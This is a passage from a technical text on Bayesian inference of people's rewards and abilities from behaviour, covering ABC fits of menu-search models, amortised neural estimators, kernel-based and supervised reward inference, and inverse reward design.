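with times in milliseconds. An error of 100 milliseconds in the mean adds 10,000 to this sum, while the same error in the standard deviation adds only 100. This reflects their decision to put the mean first, but it depends on the units. With times in seconds, the two errors would add 0.01 and 0.1, and the standard deviation would matter more.

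The posterior peaked at 244 milliseconds. With this value, the model predicted a mean search time of 0.93 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.40 seconds, close to the 0.92 and 0.38 seconds in the data. With the literature value of 400 milliseconds, it predicted a mean of 1.49 seconds.

Although the average was good, the simulated user took around four to six times as long as real people when the target was missing. These cases made up only a tenth of the data, so they had little effect on the overall mean. The search strategy also varied between training runs. Chen and colleagues had found that both people and their model tended to look at the fifth item, where the second group of related items began, but none of three new runs reproduced this pattern clearly.

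### Adding a delay, memory and peripheral vision

The second study compared the two conditions separately and extended the model in three steps. Variant 1 added the selection delay, Variant 2 added recall, and Variant 3 added peripheral vision of relevance. The table shows the peak of each posterior and the resulting predictions, with times in milliseconds.

| Model | Fixation duration | Selection delay | Recall | Time, target missing | Time, target present | Looks, target missing | Looks, target present |
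|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 210 | none | none | 1,500 | 770 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Variant 1 | 170 | 320 | none | 1,300 | 1,000 | about 6 | about 3 |
| Variant 2 | 290 | 300 | 87% | 570 | 980 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Variant 3 | 280 | 290 | 69% | 640 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Real people | – | – | – | 490 | 970 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The baseline model could not account for people rejecting a menu in half a second. It needed six fixations to reject one, and the fit partly compensated by shortening each fixation. Adding memory of menus to the model reduced the number of fixations it needed and, with the same data, raised the estimated fixation duration from 170 to 290 milliseconds. The accuracy of such an estimate therefore depends on the rest of the model.

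The number of looks is better evidence for recall than the search times are. More flexible models usually fit their own data better, but the discrepancy didn't include the number of looks, and the model still predicted it almost correctly. The looks weren't a completely independent test, though, because Kangasrääsiö and colleagues added recall after noticing that some participants rejected a menu after a single look, and added peripheral vision because the earlier model made too many looks.

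The case for peripheral vision is weaker. Variant 3 predicted the average times slightly less well than Variant 2, but it predicted their spread better. When the target was missing, Variant 2 predicted a standard deviation of 660 milliseconds, compared with 300 in the data. Adding peripheral vision also reduced the estimated recall probability from 87% to 69%, since both abilities reduce the number of looks needed.

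### Individual users

The third study fitted Variant 3 separately to five participants, chosen to include both typical and unusual ones. It kept the two time parameters at their population values and varied only the abilities. The estimated recall probability ranged from 54% to 76%, and the peripheral vision probability from 87% to 96%.

For most of the five people, the individual model reduced the error on at least three of four measures: the average time and the average number of looks, each for menus with and without the target. Part of the improvement in times is expected, because the individual models were fitted to those same times. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues reported only the peaks of these posteriors, not their widths, so we can't tell whether a difference such as 70% against 76% reflects a real difference in memory or just noise.

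The participant with the lowest recall estimate was also the one whose behaviour the model explained worst. This person made 3.1 looks when the target was missing and 2.7 when it was present, perhaps because they were unusually careful before rejecting a menu. The model had no parameter for carefulness, so the low recall estimate may reflect care rather than poor recall.

Inference for each participant took another 22 hours on 60 processors. But the simulated searches for a given θ don't depend on the participant's data, so the same simulations could be reused for every participant. Amortised inference takes advantage of this by training a network once and reusing it for each new dataset.

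### The full posterior

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski later analysed the same data with a similar model to obtain a full posterior over the fixation duration, the selection delay and the recall probability. They summarised each search by its duration and whether the target was present. This summary function is deterministic and the transition rule can only be simulated, so they used ABC. The discrepancy was the logarithm of the same kind of sum as before, totalled over the two conditions. They trained a policy for 5 million episodes at each of 1,000 parameter values, or 5 billion episodes in total.

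The fixation duration and the delay had Gaussian priors centred on 300 milliseconds, with standard deviations of 100 and 300 milliseconds respectively, both truncated at fixed limits. The recall probability had a Beta(3, 1.35) prior, which has a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The prior in the study of individual users had the same mean and standard deviation, and its mean was Variant 3's estimate. If the new prior came from that study, the analysis counted the same data twice, which would make the posterior for recall look somewhat better supported than it is. The effect may be small because the prior is broad.

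The posterior peaked at a fixation duration of 260 milliseconds, a selection delay of 50 milliseconds and a recall probability of 0.80. The fixation duration was correlated with both other parameters, because longer fixations increase the predicted search time and a higher recall probability or a shorter selection delay can offset that increase. Several combinations therefore fit about equally well, and reporting only the peak would hide this.

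Kangasrääsiö and Kaski found no significant correlation between recall and the delay. The two conditions help to separate these parameters, because a higher recall probability shortens searches for missing targets and a longer delay can't offset that when nothing is selected. However, they plotted two parameters at a time with the third fixed at its peak, so the absence of a correlation holds for a known fixation duration. When the fixation duration is uncertain, longer fixations go with both higher recall and a shorter delay, which creates a negative correlation between recall and the delay. Fixing a correlated parameter also makes the others look more certain than they are.

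They attributed the remaining uncertainty about recall to practice, since the menus were new at first and later familiar, and the uncertainty about the delay to the varying difficulty of pointing. But variation between searches is different from uncertainty about a parameter. With enough data, the posterior for a single recall probability could become very narrow even if people remembered nothing at first and nearly everything at the end. To represent learning, the model would need a recall probability that changes with practice. Bailly, Duarte and colleagues later modelled how people switch between reading in order, recalling and searching at random as they gain experience with a menu.

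### Right times, wrong eye movements

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski compared simulations at the posterior's peak with the real data. The fit used the times but not the number of looks.

| Average | Model | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Time, target missing | 430 ms | 470 ms |
| Time, target present | 980 ms | 970 ms |
| Looks, target missing | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Looks, target present | 3.1 | 2.2 |

With the target present, the predicted time is almost exactly right, but the simulated user makes about 40% more looks than real people. In the approximation for search times, a short delay offsets the extra looks. At the peak, each look takes about 300 milliseconds including the eye movement, so 3.1 looks and a 50-millisecond delay give 980 milliseconds. People made only 2.2 looks, which would take 660 milliseconds and leave about 310 for the delay. That is close to the 300 milliseconds estimated with Variant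 2, which also predicted a total of 980 but got the number of looks nearly right.

The eye-tracking data provide another estimate of the delay. Looks lasted 230 milliseconds on average when the target was missing and 420 when it was present. If this 190-millisecond difference comes from the time spent selecting the target during the last look, the delay is 2.2 × 190, or about 420 milliseconds. This calculation is crude, but like the other one it suggests that 50 milliseconds is much too short.

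The inferred fixation duration of 260 milliseconds is more plausible, since it is not far from the 230 milliseconds that the eye tracker measured when no selection was involved. The inferred recall probability of 0.80 is harder to judge. The simulated user looks too few times when the target is missing, which could mean that 0.80 is too high, but the number of looks also depends on how efficiently the simulated user searches when it doesn't remember the menu.

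The simulated user may be less efficient than an optimal one. A user who remembers the menu after the first look needs at most two looks to find the target. If that happens in 80% of searches, and the user otherwise checks the items in random order without repeats, the average is at most 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 2.5 looks. An optimal user should do at least as well, but the simulated user averages 3.1.

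One possible explanation is that Q-learning did not find a good policy. The CHI version of the model left out item lengths and trained for 20 million episodes. The later version put them back, which multiplies the maximum number of states by 3⁸, or 6,561. It also trained for only a quarter as long. Many of those states never occur, but Q-learning still had more to learn in less time. If it learned to make unnecessary looks, the inference could have shortened the selection delay to keep the total time right, turning a planning error into an error in a reward parameter. One way to test this is to train the policy at the posterior's peak for much longer and count its looks again.

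## Neural estimators trained on simulated behaviour

Amortised inference reuses one set of simulations for every new dataset, whereas the menu study repeated its simulations for each participant. The observer draws many values of θ from the prior, simulates a record x for each one, and trains a neural network on the pairs. She can then use the network to compute a posterior for any real record in a fraction of a second, without running the planner or the simulator again.

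Every simulated pair helps to train the network, even if its record looks nothing like the real one. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) gives an example in which rejection ABC keeps 30 of 2,000 simulations, while a network trained on all 2,000 approximates the posterior better. The network can use the other 1,970 because it learns how the posterior changes from one record to another. This works if similar records have similar posteriors.

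### Posterior, likelihood or ratio

In neural posterior estimation, the network takes a record and outputs a distribution over θ, written q(θ | x). In neural likelihood estimation, it takes θ and outputs a distribution over records, q(x | θ), which the observer multiplies by the prior. In neural ratio estimation, it takes both θ and x and outputs an estimate of

r(x, θ) = P(x | θ) / P(x)

P(x), the marginal probability of the record, is the likelihood averaged over the prior. By Bayes' rule, the ratio r(x, θ) is also the posterior divided by the prior, so multiplying the ratio by the prior gives the posterior.

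For Alice's 30-minute commute, the marginal probability is 0.7. The last three columns show what perfectly trained networks of each kind would output.

| Alice likes | Prior | Likelihood | Ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.036 |
| only the forest | 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.29 | 0.321 |
| only the sea | 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.29 | 0.321 |
| both | 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.29 | 0.321 |

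An observer with a posterior network can sample θ from it directly. With a likelihood or ratio network, she usually needs a sampler such as MCMC, but each step only has to evaluate the network.

### Why the loss leads to the posterior

To train a posterior network, the observer adjusts its weights to reduce the average of −log q(θ | x) over the simulated pairs. The loss for a pair is small if the network, given the record, assigns a high probability to the θ that produced it. With unlimited pairs, the average is

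L(q) = Σ_θ Σ_x P(θ) P(x | θ) [−log q(θ | x)]

The program draws θ first and then simulates x, so it produces each pair with probability P(θ) P(x | θ). By Bayes' rule, this equals P(x) P(θ | x). The pairs therefore have the same distribution as if someone had drawn a record first and then one value of θ from that record's true posterior. Rearranging the loss gives

L(q) = Σ_x P(x) KL(x) + C

KL(x) = Σ_θ P(θ | x) log [P(θ | x) / q(θ | x)]

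KL(x) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true posterior to the network's. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. C is the average of −log P(θ | x), which doesn't depend on the network. The loss is therefore lowest when q(θ | x) equals the true posterior for every record that can occur. For continuous θ or x, integrals replace the sums.

If the network gave each of the four cases a probability of 1/4, its average loss on the simulated pairs in which Alice's commute lasts 30 minutes would be log 4, or 1.39. The true posterior has the lowest possible average loss on these pairs, 1.21.

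This argument assumes unlimited simulations and a network flexible enough to represent the posterior. With continuous records, each x usually appears only once, paired with a single θ. Dax and colleagues warn that a network can memorise these pairs, in which case its posterior collapses to a point even though other values of θ would fit the record. The observer can detect this by measuring the loss on pairs held out of training. But she usually doesn't know C, so she can't use the loss to determine how far the network is from the true posterior. She needs calibration tests to find out whether the network is overconfident.

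The loss also weights each record by its probability P(x), so the network trains on few rare ones. A network that works well for most people may therefore give a poor posterior for an unusual commuter.

### Normalising flows

A posterior network that outputs only the mean and variance of a Gaussian will fit some posteriors poorly. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of inferring the angle of a throw from the distance the ball travelled. A ball that travelled 13 metres could have been thrown at a low angle or a high one, but not at one in between, so the posterior has two peaks.

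A normalising flow can represent such shapes. It draws z from a standard Gaussian and transforms it through a series of invertible steps, θ = g(z; x). Because the steps are invertible, the observer can also start from θ, recover z, and compute the density:

log q(θ | x) = log N(z; 0, I) + log |det ∂z/∂θ|

The determinant accounts for stretching. If the steps spread a small region of z over twice the volume, the density there is halved.

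In the simplest flow for a single parameter, θ = m(x) + s(x) z, where a network computes m and s from the record. The result is a Gaussian, and up to a constant the loss is

½ ((θ − m) / s)² + log s

Suppose the true fixation duration is 300 milliseconds and the network outputs a mean of 260 and a standard deviation of s. The loss is 4.2 if s is 40, 10.3 if s is 10, and 6.0 if s is 400. Training therefore discourages the network from reporting too little or too much uncertainty.

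Flows with several parameters often use coupling steps, which split the parameters into two groups. Given groups u₁ and u₂, a step keeps u₂ and replaces u₁ with

v₁ = u₁ exp(a(u₂, x)) + b(u₂, x)

Here a and b are neural networks. Subtracting b and then multiplying by exp(−a) undoes the step, so neither network has to be inverted. The next step transforms u₂ using v₁. In *Amortized Inference with User Simulations*, Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee (2023) stacked five steps based on this idea to infer the abilities of computer users.

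Flexible networks may need many simulations. In Aushev and colleagues' navigation experiment, for example, a simple posterior network was less accurate than a Gaussian process.

### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

For ratio estimation, the observer gives a classifier two kinds of pairs. A matched pair contains a θ and the record x it produced, while a shuffled pair contains a record and a θ from another simulation. Matched pairs occur with probability P(θ, x). Shuffling makes θ and x independent, so shuffled pairs occur with probability P(θ) P(x).

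The classifier outputs d(θ, x), its estimated probability that a pair is matched. With equal numbers of both kinds, the standard cross-entropy loss for each possible pair is proportional to

−P(θ, x) log d − P(θ) P(x) log(1 − d)

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives

d = P(θ, x) / [P(θ, x) + P(θ) P(x)]

The ratio then follows from the classifier's output:

d / (1 − d) = P(θ, x) / [P(θ) P(x)] = P(x | θ) / P(x)

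The pair in which Alice likes neither kind of scenery and her commute takes 30 minutes has probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 among matched pairs and 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 among shuffled ones. The best classifier therefore outputs 0.025/(0.025 + 0.175) = 0.125, and the ratio is 0.125/0.875 = 0.14, as in the table.

Gutmann and colleagues also used a classifier, but theirs separated real records from simulated ones, and they had to retrain it for every θ. A ratio network takes θ as an input and doesn't use the real record until after training.

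Unlike a flow, a classifier doesn't have to be invertible, so the observer has more freedom in designing it. However, Dax and colleagues note that training can become difficult when each record narrows θ to a small region. Most shuffled pairs then combine a record with a θ that could hardly have produced it, which makes the ratio hard to learn accurately.

### Several records and new priors

When records are independent given θ, their likelihoods multiply. An observer can therefore train a likelihood or ratio network on single commutes and apply it to a month of them. Deistler and colleagues point out that a posterior network has to train on whole simulated datasets, which usually takes more simulations. This matters less in reward inference if planning takes most of the computation, because the observer can simulate many episodes from each policy without planning again.

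She could also combine the posteriors for single records:

P(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ P(θ | x₁) ⋯ P(θ | xₙ) / P(θ)ⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying many network outputs also multiplies their errors. If a network overstates the evidence for one value of θ over another by 1% on every record, the product over 200 records overstates it by a factor of about 7.

A network that takes the whole dataset as input avoids this problem. It usually has an encoder, which reduces any number of records to a fixed-length list of features. The observer trains the encoder together with the rest of the network, so she doesn't have to choose the features herself, as she would in ABC.

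The likelihood doesn't depend on the prior, so the observer can change her prior and keep using a likelihood network, as long as its training covered the relevant values of θ. A posterior network has the prior built in, because the prior determined how often each θ appeared in the training data. If she changes her prior, she has to retrain the network or reweight its output.

### One-off and sequential training

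If the observer has only one record, training a network to handle every possible record is wasteful. Sequential methods instead train the network in rounds, similar to the rounds of sequential ABC. The first round draws parameters from the prior, and later rounds draw them from the current estimate of the posterior for the real record.

A posterior network then needs a correction. Suppose the first round finds the right posterior for Alice's 30-minute commute, and the second round draws θ from it. Without a correction, the network would use that posterior as its prior and count the evidence from the commute twice. It would give a probability of 0.004 that Alice likes neither kind of scenery, as if the observer had seen two such commutes.

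The usual correction is to weight each pair by the prior probability of θ divided by the probability of drawing it in this round. Alice's "neither" case would have a weight of 7 and the others a weight of 0.78. In larger problems, a few rare draws can have very large weights and make training unstable. Likelihood networks don't need the weights, because P(x | θ) doesn't depend on how often θ appears.

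Sequential training suits a single dataset with expensive simulations. One-off training is better for many datasets, or when the answer has to be immediate.

### One policy for all parameters

An estimator that is trained only once needs data from across the whole prior. Moon and colleagues simulated the menu-search model at about 262,000 values of θ. If each value had taken six hours, as in the original menu study, one processor would have needed 180 years.

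They avoided this by training a single policy that takes θ as an input. The policy is a network that receives the state and the parameters and outputs an estimate of Q(s, a; θ) for every action. Each training episode uses a particular θ, which determines the rewards and the simulated user's abilities. Q-learning then moves the estimate towards

R(s, a; θ) + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′; θ)

The policy uses the same weights for every θ, so training it with 250-millisecond fixations also improves it for 260-millisecond ones. According to the supplementary material for *Amortized Inference with User Simulations*, the menu-search policy had only about 6,500 weights. Its first layer received the 18 numbers describing the state, and all three of its layers received the four parameters.

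Such a policy also speeds up methods that don't use a posterior network. In an earlier study, Moon and colleagues combined this kind of policy with ABC and reduced the time for a fit from days to one or two hours.

The posterior can only be as good as the policy that generated the training data. An optimal Alice switches abruptly to the forest road when F, her pleasure in the forest, passes 1. A smooth policy network may blur this switch and send her through the forest at F = 0.95. The posterior network would then learn the correct posterior for this slightly suboptimal agent rather than for an optimal one.

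Data simulated from a single policy may also omit the variation between training runs that Kangasrääsiö and colleagues found in the menu model. A posterior network trained on such data learns only from the patterns that policy happened to learn, so its posterior may be too narrow. The observer can check for both problems by training separate policies at a few values of θ and comparing the records they produce.

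### Three tasks with real users

Moon and colleagues tested the whole procedure on three existing models of computer users. Most of the eleven parameters describe abilities rather than preferences. The two time parameters in menu search are the most clearly connected to rewards.

The menu-search study used data from 18 of the participants in the experiment by Bailly and colleagues. The network's input was only four numbers per person: the mean and standard deviation of search times with the target present, and the same two with it absent. From these, the network inferred the fixation duration, the selection delay and the probabilities of recall and peripheral vision.

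In the pointing task, 20 people clicked on moving circles. The network received the cursor's path in each of 600 trials and inferred four parameters: visual noise, motor noise, the precision of the person's internal clock, and how far ahead the person planned.

The typing data came from 1,057 people who typed sentences on their phones with one finger. From the speed, errors and corrections in each sentence, the network inferred three parameters: the chance of noticing a mistake without looking at the text, the balance between speed and accuracy, and the finger's motor resources.

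| | Menu search | Pointing | Typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 18 | 20 | 1,057 |
| Values of θ simulated | 262,000 | 262,000 | 66,000 |
| Simulated trials | 67 million | 8 million | 1 million |
| Time to simulate | 1.5 hours | 7 hours | 14 hours |
| Time to train the posterior network | 10 hours | 30 hours | 15 hours |
| Inference for all users | 0.2 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| ABC | 37 hours for one group fit | 30 hours for all users | no comparison |

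The table leaves out the time spent training the policies. For menu search, simulation and network training took 11.5 hours on one workstation, while the ABC fit took 37 hours on 100 processors. Much of this saving probably comes from the shared policy.

The pointing task shows the benefit of the posterior network more clearly, because the ABC analysis also used a policy conditioned on θ. ABC took 1.5 hours per user, while the network took 37 hours before its first inference. If the computers were comparable, amortisation starts to save time at about 25 users. With 20 users, the network took slightly longer in total, but each further user would take 125 milliseconds.

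### How accurate were the estimates?

To check accuracy, Moon and colleagues simulated records from 100 known values of θ and compared these values with the peaks of the inferred posteriors. In menu search, the R² between them (1 is a perfect match) was 0.74 for fixation duration, 0.87 for selection delay and 0.82 for recall, but only 0.33 for peripheral vision.

They then compared the fitted models' behaviour with real trials held back from the fit. They used three measures of difference for each of four features: search time and number of looks, each with the target present and absent. Fitting each person separately gave the closest match on 9 of the 12 measures. But the ABC parameters came from a single fit to the whole group, so the fairer comparison is with the network's group fit, which was also closer than ABC on 9 of the 12.

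In one of the exceptions, where the target was missing, the network's group fit got the average search time wrong by 267 milliseconds, compared with 66 for ABC. The individual fits were wrong by 187 milliseconds. These errors are serious because people take only about half a second to reject a menu.

The pointing study is a harder test because separate experiments had measured three of the participants' abilities. The table shows R² against the true parameters for simulated users and against the measured abilities for real users.

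| Parameter | Network, simulated users | Network, real users | ABC, real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual noise | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Motor noise | 0.38 | 0.37 | not recovered |
| Clock precision | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The network recovered visual noise almost perfectly in simulations but poorly in real people. Either the model misrepresents how people see the target, or the separate experiment measured a somewhat different ability. ABC did better on this parameter with the same participants, so the network may also be more sensitive than ABC to differences between real and simulated behaviour.

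The cursor paths contain more information about motor noise than the posterior network's estimates capture. In simulations, that network recovered motor noise with an R² of 0.38, while a network that outputs a single estimate instead of a distribution, reported in the supplementary material, reached 0.65. Part of the gap may come from using the posterior's peak as the estimate. If the single-estimate network minimises squared error, it learns the posterior mean, which is a better estimate by that criterion.

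In the typing task, R² was between 0.71 and 0.96 in simulations. For real behaviour, the baseline was parameter values from the literature instead of ABC. The individual fits were closer to the data than this baseline on 10 of 12 measures, but they predicted the average number of backspaces less well.

Across this large sample, Moon and colleagues found a weak correlation between age and motor resources (r = 0.18), with younger people having more. They found no significant correlation between age and the speed–accuracy balance. That result is weaker evidence, because their simulations showed that it takes about 128 sentences to estimate this parameter as well as possible, and the average participant had typed 13.5.

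The typing task also shows how much the training prior matters. Moon and colleagues trained one network with a uniform prior and another with a prior centred on values from the literature. When they drew test users from the literature-based prior, R² for the speed–accuracy balance was 0.71 with the network trained on that prior and 0.10 with the network trained on the uniform one. The differences were much smaller in menu search.

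When the pointing network was trained on one half of the range of target sizes and speeds and tested on the other half, it recovered visual noise and clock precision as well as before, but R² for motor noise fell from 0.41 to 0.29. A network may therefore give worse estimates if the real task differs from the simulated one, even when the parameters lie within the prior.

These comparisons concern point estimates and predictions. They don't show whether the posteriors have the right width.

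### Learning from tasks with known rewards

*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimates the likelihood without a planner or a simulator. It assumes that the observer has behaviour from several tasks with known reward functions, and a small amount from a new task whose rewards are unknown. For example, hospital notes may state what earlier clinicians were trying to achieve, and the observer wants to infer the goals of a new clinician.

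The method uses a kernel density estimate, which is a weighted count of similar cases. For a candidate θ, the estimated probability of a state s and action a is

P(s, a | θ) ≈ Σⱼ wⱼ(θ) K((s, a), (sⱼ, aⱼ))

wⱼ(θ) = K′(θ, θⱼ) / Σₗ K′(θ, θₗ)

The sum runs over the earlier state-action pairs. K and K′ are bell-shaped functions that are large when their two arguments are close, so an earlier case counts most if it involved similar behaviour and rewards.

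Suppose the observer knows two other commuters who get no pleasure from the sea. One has F = 0 and takes the direct road, and the other has F = 2 and takes the forest road. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1 for F, and counting only exact matches of the route, the estimated probability that someone with F = 1.5 takes the forest road is 0.73, while the correct value is 1. For F = 0.5, the estimate is 0.27 and the correct value is 0. Adding commuters with F near the switch and narrowing the kernel would reduce these errors.

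Mandyam and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data from both the earlier tasks and the new one, the posterior concentrates on rewards that produce the same behaviour as the true ones. The proof requires the earlier reward functions to cover the whole range of possibilities, but their experiments used only two to four. The estimates between and beyond these few depend heavily on the kernel.

Kernel density estimates also work poorly with many parameters. On a 5 × 5 grid with a separate reward for each cell, the average inferred reward function led to the correct corner but was wrong in some other cells. For larger problems, Mandyam and colleagues inferred the weights of a few features instead.

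One experiment used a simulated sepsis ward and four earlier tasks, with 46 patient measurements and the treatment compressed into three features. It measured how much true reward an agent would lose by acting on a reward function drawn from the posterior. With fewer than 1,000 samples from the new task, the loss was lower than or similar to that of AVRIL, the variational method of Chan and van der Schaar. Giving AVRIL a prior based on the earlier tasks didn't remove this advantage.

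### Networks that replace the user

Some applications need to predict a person's next action but do not need the parameters. *Differentiable User Models* (Hämäläinen, Çelikok and Kaski, 2023) trains two networks together to make such predictions. The first takes a person's past behaviour and outputs a distribution over z, a list of numbers that describes the person. The second takes z and the current state and predicts the next action. During training, the first network receives part of each simulated user's behaviour, and the second predicts the rest.

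Together, the two networks replace the simulator and the calculation of the posterior. They are also differentiable, so other machine-learning systems can use them in gradient-based training. The drawback is that z has no predefined meaning, so an observer can't read a reward parameter from it or state a prior over rewards in terms of it.

Hämäläinen and colleagues tested the networks on simulated menu searches. The networks predicted 93.7% of actions correctly with no information about a user, and 95.3% after one observed search. The original model with the user's true parameters reached 97.0%. A predictor that ignored individual differences got 92.1%, so personal information could add little in this task.

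An assistant that used the predictions watched simulated users search one submenu and then suggested where to look next. This reduced the average search time from 4.8 to 2.6 seconds, about the same as with an assistant that was given the target. The predictions took 8 milliseconds per action, fast enough to keep up with a person.

Hämäläinen and colleagues also trained the networks on a faulty model that sent about 35% of eye movements to random places. The networks still predicted about 85% of actions correctly, compared with about 65% for the faulty model. A systematic bias, such as always overestimating people's memory, could be harder to correct than these random errors, which are relatively easy to average out.

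In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, Straub and colleagues replace only the decision-maker with a neural network. In their models, a person receives a noisy measurement, combines it with prior beliefs, and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. For many cost functions, no formula gives this action, so they train a network to output an action given the model's parameters and the measurement. Training minimises the expected cost directly, so it doesn't require examples of correct actions.

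The network serves the same purpose as a policy conditioned on θ, but for single decisions instead of sequences. Once it is trained, the observer can compute the likelihood and sample from the posterior with ordinary gradient-based MCMC. She can change the prior over the parameters without retraining, as long as the new prior stays within the range covered by the training.

### Single estimates and families of models

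A network can also map behaviour straight to one reward function. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains such a network on examples of behaviour with known rewards. The behaviour can be suboptimal in any way that the examples cover, so the method needs no explicit model of people's mistakes. But the result is a point estimate, which doesn't show which other rewards would explain the behaviour.

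For Alice's 30-minute commute, the best single estimate under squared error is the posterior mean, which is 1.29 for both F and S. This suggests someone who moderately enjoys both kinds of scenery, although each value can only be 0 or 2. It also doesn't show that if she doesn't like the forest, she probably likes the sea.

More recent networks such as CogFormer cover a family of cognitive models instead of a single one. Using this approach to infer rewards from sequential behaviour would require training data that includes planned behaviour from every model in the family. A shared policy would then need to take both the choice of model and the parameters as inputs.

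## Inference from a designer's stated reward function

Sometimes the observer has no record of behaviour but does have a reward function that someone wrote for a limited purpose. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects the robot to encounter only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and dirt paths. If the robot later encounters lava, her function gives the lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that maximises the function as written may drive straight through.

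Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reward function a designer writes a proxy and treat it as evidence about the true reward function. The designer chose the proxy because it produced good behaviour in a training environment, so it provides some information about the rewards that mattered there but almost none about terrain absent from that environment, such as lava. Inverse reward design (IRD) computes a posterior over the true rewards from the proxy and the training environment.

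The observer can see the whole proxy and score how well it fits any candidate for the true reward function, but turning those scores into probabilities is difficult.

### A likelihood with an unknown constant

Let θ be the true reward parameters and w the parameters of the proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that rewards are weighted sums of features. A planner works out how the robot would behave in the training environment if it pursued w, and μ(w) is the expected total of each feature along the way. The true reward of that behaviour is θ · μ(w). The designer is more likely to write a proxy if this number is high:

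P(w | θ) = exp(β θ · μ(w)) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) = Σ_w′ exp(β θ · μ(w′))

The coefficient β measures how reliably the designer picks good proxies. The sum runs over every proxy she could have written, and becomes an integral if the weights are continuous. The posterior is then

P(θ | w) = P(θ) exp(β θ · μ(w)) / [Z(θ) P(w)]

The denominator contains two constants. P(w), the marginal probability of the proxy, is the same for every θ, so it cancels in MCMC. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues point out in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) that computing it would take no extra planning. Z(θ) varies with θ, so it doesn't cancel, and each of its terms needs a planner run to find μ(w′). Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay named such posteriors "doubly intractable" in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (2006).

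The observer runs the planner for each proxy rather than for each θ. Once she has μ(w′) for every proxy, she can compute Z(θ) for any number of candidates with ordinary arithmetic. Exact computation is therefore easy with a hundred possible proxies but impossible with a continuum.

### Three proxies and a lawn

Suppose a robot can reach its target by three routes. Going round the lawn takes 4 minutes, cutting the corner takes 2 minutes and crosses 1 square of grass, and driving straight across takes 1 minute and crosses 3 squares. The designer can write one of three proxies, all of which subtract 1 point per minute. The first also subtracts 3 points per square of grass, which makes the robot go round. The second subtracts 1 point per square, which makes it cut the corner, and the third subtracts nothing for grass, which makes it drive straight across.

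There are two equally likely candidates for the true reward function. Both subtract 1 point per minute, but one subtracts nothing for grass and the other subtracts 3 points per square. With β = 1, the model gives these probabilities:

| Proxy's penalty per square | Robot's route | True reward if grass doesn't matter | True reward if grass matters | Probability of proxy if grass doesn't matter | Probability of proxy if grass matters |
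|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | round the lawn | −4 | −4 | 0.035 | 0.730 |
| 1 | across the corner | −2 | −5 | 0.259 | 0.268 |
| 0 | straight across | −1 | −10 | 0.705 | 0.002 |

The designer writes the proxy with the penalty of 3. The posterior probability that grass matters is then 0.730 / (0.730 + 0.035) ≈ 0.95. An observer who left out Z(θ) would compare exp(−4) with exp(−4) and conclude that the proxy gives no evidence about whether grass matters. The evidence comes from the proxies the designer rejected, because she could have done much better with either of them if grass didn't matter.

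Leaving out the constant can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose the candidate that ignores grass also awards 3 points for reaching the target. Every route reaches it, so the bonus can't influence the designer's choice, and the correct posterior is unchanged. Without the constant, the bonus multiplies that candidate's score by e³, or about 20, and the observer would be 95% sure that grass doesn't matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that adding the same amount to a feature on every path doesn't change the IRD posterior.

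### Two approximations

When there are too many proxies to list, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest drawing N of them at random and running the planner on each. They then replace the constant with

Ẑ(θ) = exp(β θ · μ(θ)) + Σᵢ exp(β θ · μ(wᵢ))

The first term treats the candidate θ as if it were one of the proxies. (The published formula omits the exponential from this term, apparently by mistake.) They found that this term helped in practice, and the lawn example shows why. If the sample contained only the two proxies that penalise grass, the sum for the candidate that ignores grass would lack its largest term. That candidate's likelihood would more than triple, and the probability that grass matters would fall from 0.95 to 0.86. Adding the candidate to the sum restores the missing term, but it also requires another planner run for every θ and makes the sum systematically too large relative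 to a plain random sample.

Even without the extra term, the estimate doesn't qualify for pseudo-marginal MCMC. That method requires an unbiased estimate of the likelihood, and here the estimated quantity, Z, is in the denominator. If Z is 2, an estimate that is equally likely to be 1 or 3 is unbiased, but its reciprocal averages 0.67 instead of 0.5.

The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over paths. It comes from maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that an agent takes a path ξ with probability proportional to exp(θ · φ(ξ)), where φ(ξ) is the path's feature totals. The approximate posterior is

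P(θ | w) ∝ P(θ) exp(β θ · μ(w)) / [Σ_ξ exp(θ · φ(ξ))]^β

This is the posterior an observer would get from β demonstrations whose average features are μ(w). The robot computes what the proxy would make it do in the training environment, treats this behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and runs IRL. It no longer has to plan for proxies that the designer didn't write, but it still has to sum over the paths for every θ.

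In the lawn example the two sums are identical, since each route corresponds to exactly one proxy. The sums differ when many proxies produce the same behaviour. If eight of ten possible proxies sent the robot round the lawn, the IRD model would give a probability of only 0.81 that grass matters, because even a careless designer would probably have picked one of the eight. The path-based approximation counts each route once and still gives 0.95. Which answer is better depends on whether designers choose among weights or have a route in mind and look for weights that produce it.

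### The exchange algorithm

Murray and colleagues found a way to sample from the exact posterior without computing Z(θ). They built on an earlier method by Møller and others, which needed a good guess at the parameters before sampling began and could have a low acceptance rate. Applied to IRD, their exchange algorithm repeats these steps:

1. From the current value θ, propose a new value θ′.
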